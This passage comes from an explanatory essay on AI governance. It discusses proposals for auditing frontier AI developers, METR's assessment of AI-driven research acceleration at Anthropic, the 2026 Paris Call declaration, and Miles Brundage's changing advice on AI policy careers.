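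Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the company they audit chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

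American state laws have not gone this far. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, rely mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under SB 53, they must also describe their use of outside evaluators, but they do not have to hire any. *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies a gap in this reliance on transparency. Many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret, so a published plan cannot show outsiders whether a company is following it.

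### What an outside assessment could show

The best recent example of outsiders working with secret information is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and three of its staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters in a race because a developer whose models help build better models could quickly pull ahead of its rivals.

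Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 people and examining employee surveys, computing and staffing figures, and internal performance data, including data on unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies.

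Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its team found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them, which is much better than silent editing. But Ajeya Cotra pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version, so she was in much the same position as any other reader.

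The race model supports Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Details of how a leader works faster could help a rival close the gap, and a smaller Δ leaves less room for safety. But METR's headline finding also gives rivals information about capability, and a rival that reads it may conclude that it is falling behind and has to take more risks. An auditor can keep the technical details private, but anything it tells the public about how fast a company is moving will also reach the company's competitors.

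The assessment did challenge the company's own account. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI is automating that research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, though the timing does not prove that METR changed the company's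 mind.

On the four-level scale, METR's work had some features of AAL-2, since it drew on a lot of internal evidence and reached a less comfortable conclusion than the company had. It dealt with one question rather than auditing Anthropic as a whole, and Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. The work also shows only what a willing company will allow. A developer that is cutting corners has the most reason to refuse such a review, and Brundage's 2017 idea was meant to deter refusal.

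### The Paris Call and the developers outside it

On 9 November 2026, several governments and developers promised more cooperation at a meeting in Paris hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open to others, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had been added, and the Japanese firm Sakana AI was no longer listed. The drafters had also added "verification" to the areas where they wanted immediate results.

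The Paris Call is more specific than the Asilomar principle on corner-cutting. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also agreed to publish evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out anything sensitive, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Common formats and shared warnings would help with the problem that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described by giving each company some evidence of what the others are doing.

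The promise on outside testing is weaker. In one passage, the signers commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the oversight of national authorities. But in the passage on developers' own duties, companies will support such evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could sign without changing anything it does. The declaration also sets no penalty for breaking a promise and gives signers no access to anything they would otherwise lack, so it provides little of the incentive that Brundage was looking for.

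Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the signers had set no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. Under the race model, the absences matter because a signer that slows down to let outsiders test its system loses ground to Google, which has made no such promise. The signers may still keep their commitments if these are easy to meet, but such commitments probably do little to restrain them.

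China's absence is also awkward because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are some months behind the leaders. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts models within a year of the leaders as frontier models, so the audits it proposes would cover their developers too. Brundage's premise that few organisations can compete still holds for training such a model, which takes resources that no random individual has. But an individual no longer needs to train one, and a club that shares the latest breakthroughs with its members gives them a head start of months.

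Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, which limits how long an audit stays valid. An auditor may confirm that a developer's safeguards work on the day of release, and a user may remove them the following week. The signers in Paris acknowledged this danger and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open models, but they did not commit to any particular measure.

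## Careers in AI policy: the advice and the demand for people

More than half of the interview is careers advice. When Wiblin asked what kind of person would be most valuable if they could take any job, Brundage said he didn't have an answer. Wiblin then asked whether there was a vacancy Brundage wished somebody would fill. Brundage named a policy researcher position at DeepMind and told listeners who would be good candidates to apply.

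### Where to work and what to learn

In the guide, Brundage described four kinds of work: researching policy, carrying it out inside governments and companies, campaigning for it, and recruiting others by matching them with employers and persuading them that the subject is important. He encouraged people with research experience to do research, because campaigners still had few good proposals to promote.

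Brundage told Wiblin that policy researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI did much the same work as he did at Oxford, but could see which problems came up as engineers built real systems. A job in Congress or a political party would give someone a similar sense of what is practical in politics. Much of this knowledge is not in print. In the guide, he wrote that people who work in or near the institutions learn who matters, which "levers to pull" and which issues are not up for discussion.

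Wiblin worried that someone could rise through government and end up on a committee with no say over AI. Brundage advised people to be opportunistic and move if their committee became irrelevant. He suggested that Americans with technical training consider the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which place scientists in Congress and federal agencies. He was lukewarm about military and intelligence jobs, which he thought were most useful at senior levels and on the policy side. He was keener on arms control, which people in AI safety and policy knew little about. He also thought governments clearly needed some in-house AI experts to deal with a crisis and think about AI's effects on employment.

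Brundage did not set a minimum level of technical knowledge. He said someone who has read the literature on surveillance and coercion can contribute to the study of AI in authoritarian states, while the game theory of arms races could use people with very strong technical backgrounds. He was more demanding in the guide, where he suggested reading about three AI papers a week and learning enough to pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference. He also wanted people to know one discipline deeply and many others a little.

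Brundage told Wiblin that an advanced degree opens up more jobs, partly because universities require one for some posts and pay grades, but that it takes years a person might spend better elsewhere. People could choose from a wide range of subjects. Those at his institute who were interested in AI and the future were studying, or about to study, machine learning, cybersecurity and zoology.

Anyone who couldn't get the right job at once should consider a wide range of related jobs. A technology policy job at a company, even one unrelated to AI, would build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that make more influential work possible later. Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a more direct test in an appendix to the guide. Self-directed people could spend 50 to 500 hours on one of the field's open questions and see how far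 they got.

Wiblin also asked whether people who did not feel on top of the subject should hold back, since they might feed a race, discredit the field or encourage bad regulation. Brundage expected "Terminator pictures" and dismissive critics whatever anyone did. He recommended that newcomers take a middle course by building confidence gradually, comparing their beliefs with surveys of experts and staying modest about subjects they know little about.

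This advice is sensible for someone about to publish an article, but less helpful to an official who has to draft a rule by a deadline. Brundage did not say how to avoid writing a bad rule. In the guide, he both urged caution and told newcomers to "dive in headfirst". The two are consistent if newcomers commit fully to studying but are slower to start campaigning.

### What a "desperate need" could mean

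80,000 Hours used the phrase "desperate need" for AI strategists and policy experts in the interview's title, and Wiblin ended the interview by saying that many people considered this the most neglected area within AI safety. Earlier, though, he had told Brundage that he often met very smart people who wanted to do this work, and that few groups were hiring. Brundage called jobs at the AI labs "pretty competitive".

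These remarks are consistent as long as "need" does not mean vacancies. A problem can be important and neglected while nobody has the money or the managers to employ more people on it. Even when a job is open, one more applicant may make little difference. Suppose the best candidate would do work worth 100 and the runner-up work worth 90. The best candidate then adds only 10 by applying, but would add 100 if nobody else could do the job. Brundage and Wiblin gave reasons to think the problem mattered, but said much less about how many jobs were open or how much an extra applicant would add.

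Three months later Carrick Flynn, who had been the Future of Humanity Institute's main recruiter for over a year, was blunter. In a post on AI strategy careers that he no longer endorses, he argued that most people who wanted to do this work, however talented, could not yet contribute directly because the questions were so tangled and the institutes so small. He thought the field most lacked "disentanglement research", his term for work that turns tangled questions into ones that others can study. Flynn had tried it and failed, and he could not say what made people good at it. The only useful sign he knew of was having done it well before.

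He thought most practical policy work would have to wait for this research. He found only three or four recommendations he could safely make to governments: fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid arms races and, tentatively, pay for joint research projects in neutral countries. Commenting on a draft, Brundage said detailed proposals were unlikely to hold up yet. He mentioned subsidies for developers that allow inspections as an alternative to the joint projects, an arrangement similar to the one he had outlined to Wiblin.

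Flynn advised people to persist by building their skills and getting into influential positions, especially in the US government, so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear. He also wanted some people immediately, including specialists in Chinese politics and international relations. His institute had four operations posts to fill.

Some readers doubted that anyone could untangle the questions from outside. One with experience of the medical establishment wrote that ten clever outsiders theorising about it would produce nonsense an insider could refute in minutes. AI strategy might therefore depend on people who had spent years inside governments and companies, even if they worked on less important problems there. Another reader, who said they had an inside view of Washington, pointed out that officials would make policy whether or not the strategists were ready, and that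 those who spoke up early would have more influence on how officials saw the subject.

Flynn and the first critic would have sent many newcomers to the same jobs. Flynn saw those jobs as preparation, while the critic thought the field would get its answers from people doing them. The critic has the better case on questions such as what a legislature will accept, which academic research alone can't settle. Experience is less useful for predicting how countries would behave if one gained a decisive lead in AI, because no institution has faced that yet.

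### Talent gaps and rejected applicants

By 2017, 80,000 Hours had been saying for two years that some problems were short of workers rather than money, notably in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). The phrase "talent gap" led some readers to assume that a talented person could easily get a job. In November 2018 the charity's co-founder, Benjamin Todd, tried to correct this in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. He argued that fields are short of specific skills, and that an employer often has a gap because few people fit the description.

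For AI, Todd listed machine learning researchers who understood safety, people who could run small organisations, researchers who could do Flynn's kind of untangling, and policy experts with the standing to hold influential government positions. He estimated that a typical application process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants. An employer that accepted three times the usual share would still reject at least 70%.

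80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Leaders of the movement's organisations said in surveys that they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior employee, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet they hired slowly and turned away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours explained in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) that the figures applied to people whom an employer had already found and begun to train and trust. An organisation with fewer than 30 staff can take on only a few newcomers a year, so it may value its latest recruit highly and still have no room for the next good applicant. One reader replied that these groups had enough talent available but lacked the capacity to use it.

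Such employers could demand a lot from applicants. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous account from early 2019, describes 20 applications that led to no offers, though the applicant dropped out of three. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and spent seven to eight weeks of full-time work on applications. Few of the jobs concerned AI policy, but one was project manager for the AI governance group at Brundage's former institute. Another person replied that they had won a place on a research programme at the same institute, and credited savings of more than $10,000 and parents who could house them if necessary.

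*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a later complaint, reports about 25 applications for jobs that each attracted hundreds of candidates, including one with more than 1,200. Because people who get jobs have less reason to write about their search, such posts are poor evidence of the average applicant's chances, but they are better evidence that employers in the movement had plenty of willing applicants. An appeal for more applicants in general would have done little to relieve the shortages on Todd's list.

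### The advice revised

Brundage had begun to revise his advice by 2019. He told 80,000 Hours that the distinction between short-term and long-term AI policy was "super overblown", and admitted that he had helped to spread it. In the guide, he had described short-term work largely as a way to gain experience for more important long-term work. But if the same officials, companies and policies are likely to matter for both, an ordinary policy job is worth more in its own right than he had suggested.

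By April 2024 Brundage was giving careers advice several times a week. He wrote in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers* (2024) that the field had changed so much that his old advice was "basically obsolete". Many AI policy jobs in government were very new, and Anthropic was only a few years old. He told people not to plan for one dream job, because it was unlikely to be open when they needed it. 80,000 Hours now warns that the 2017 guide is probably outdated, and directs US citizens to separate advice on American policy.

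Brundage had the impression that the field had too few senior researchers who could work independently and supervise others, and too many junior ones who needed supervision. He meant too many for the available jobs, and still thought the world needed a bigger field. He thought the imbalance existed because the field was young and experience takes time. Governments were hiring more people, which could create junior jobs but could also take senior people away from the juniors they were supervising elsewhere. Brundage did not know the data well and guessed that nobody had examined it carefully.

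In 2017 he had expected competition to ease slightly as the labs built larger teams. The number of jobs did grow, but by his own account junior applicants still had a low chance of being hired. He advised them to take related work, publish on AI policy in the meantime and get some experience of managing people, because the field lacked people with that experience. For technical knowledge, he now put the most weight on trying out many AI systems. He also urged people to "just apply", since applying takes only time, though it can take a lot of it. The rejected applicant of 2019 had spent 50 hours applying to a single research programme.

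The 2024 advice is also franker than the interview about the drawbacks of each place to work. Brundage compared them as follows:

| Setting | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Early knowledge of new models and a part in decisions about them | Less choice of topic, limits on publishing, and doubts about neutrality |
| Government | Knowledge of what is politically feasible, and information from across society | Less choice of topic and limits on publishing |
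| Academia | Deep study, teaching and freedom to publish | Less money, computing power and inside information |
| Civil society | Contact with public opinion, and a chance to hold companies and governments to account | Less money, computing power and inside information |

The shortage of well-defined questions that Flynn described seems to have eased since 2017. In October 2025 Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that people no longer had to be theorists or policy specialists to help AI turn out well, because there was probably a use for whatever skills they had. Anthropic recruits such people, and he was speaking about AI safety work as a whole, not just policy. A use for someone's skills also doesn't guarantee a paid job. Even so, he described a field with plenty of concrete work, while Flynn had told most people to prepare and wait.

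### Six years at OpenAI

Brundage followed his own advice about the labs. He joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist, became head of policy research and ended as senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most or all tasks humans can. Brundage writes in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that his teams started the company's programme of testing by outside experts. They also led work on its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. Both would have been hard to do from a university.

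His colleague Jack Clark described another benefit of being on the inside in the 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said companies usually sent someone who knew policy to talk to officials and kept the people who knew the technology at head office, so neither side learned enough. Clark spent perhaps half his time as a "translator", explaining to policymakers where AI might go over the next four or five years. He encouraged people interested in AI policy to do some of this by writing newsletters, because legislators' staff kept telling him they needed more to read.

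Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and found it hard to say which of his reasons mattered most. He had too little time for research he considered important, and the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and knew that people had reason to distrust policy ideas from a company with money at stake. He had also done much of what he set out to do there. He accepted that a company needs some publishing rules and had helped to write OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) pointed to an earlier dispute in which chief executive Sam Altman berated board member Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

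OpenAI then broke up the AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other teams, as Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported. Brundage later founded the auditing non-profit AVERI.

His career supports the advice to join a lab for someone who wants to learn how it works and change what it does. It is less encouraging for a researcher who wants to publish freely or be seen as neutral, and he had not raised either problem with Wiblin. He also joined OpenAI early and rose to a senior post, so someone who joins now that the company is much larger may have less influence. Even so, Brundage thought that many or most people who could work at OpenAI should do so, especially on safety and security. Dean Ball has since made the opposite move, leaving a think tank to build a policy team at OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

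Governments now have some of the in-house experts Brundage called for in 2017. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has staff who can test the strongest models themselves. But when he left OpenAI, Brundage still thought the US government had too few. He asked Congress to robustly fund the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced AI chips and which he called severely understaffed. Congress had to fund these jobs before better-prepared applicants could fill them.
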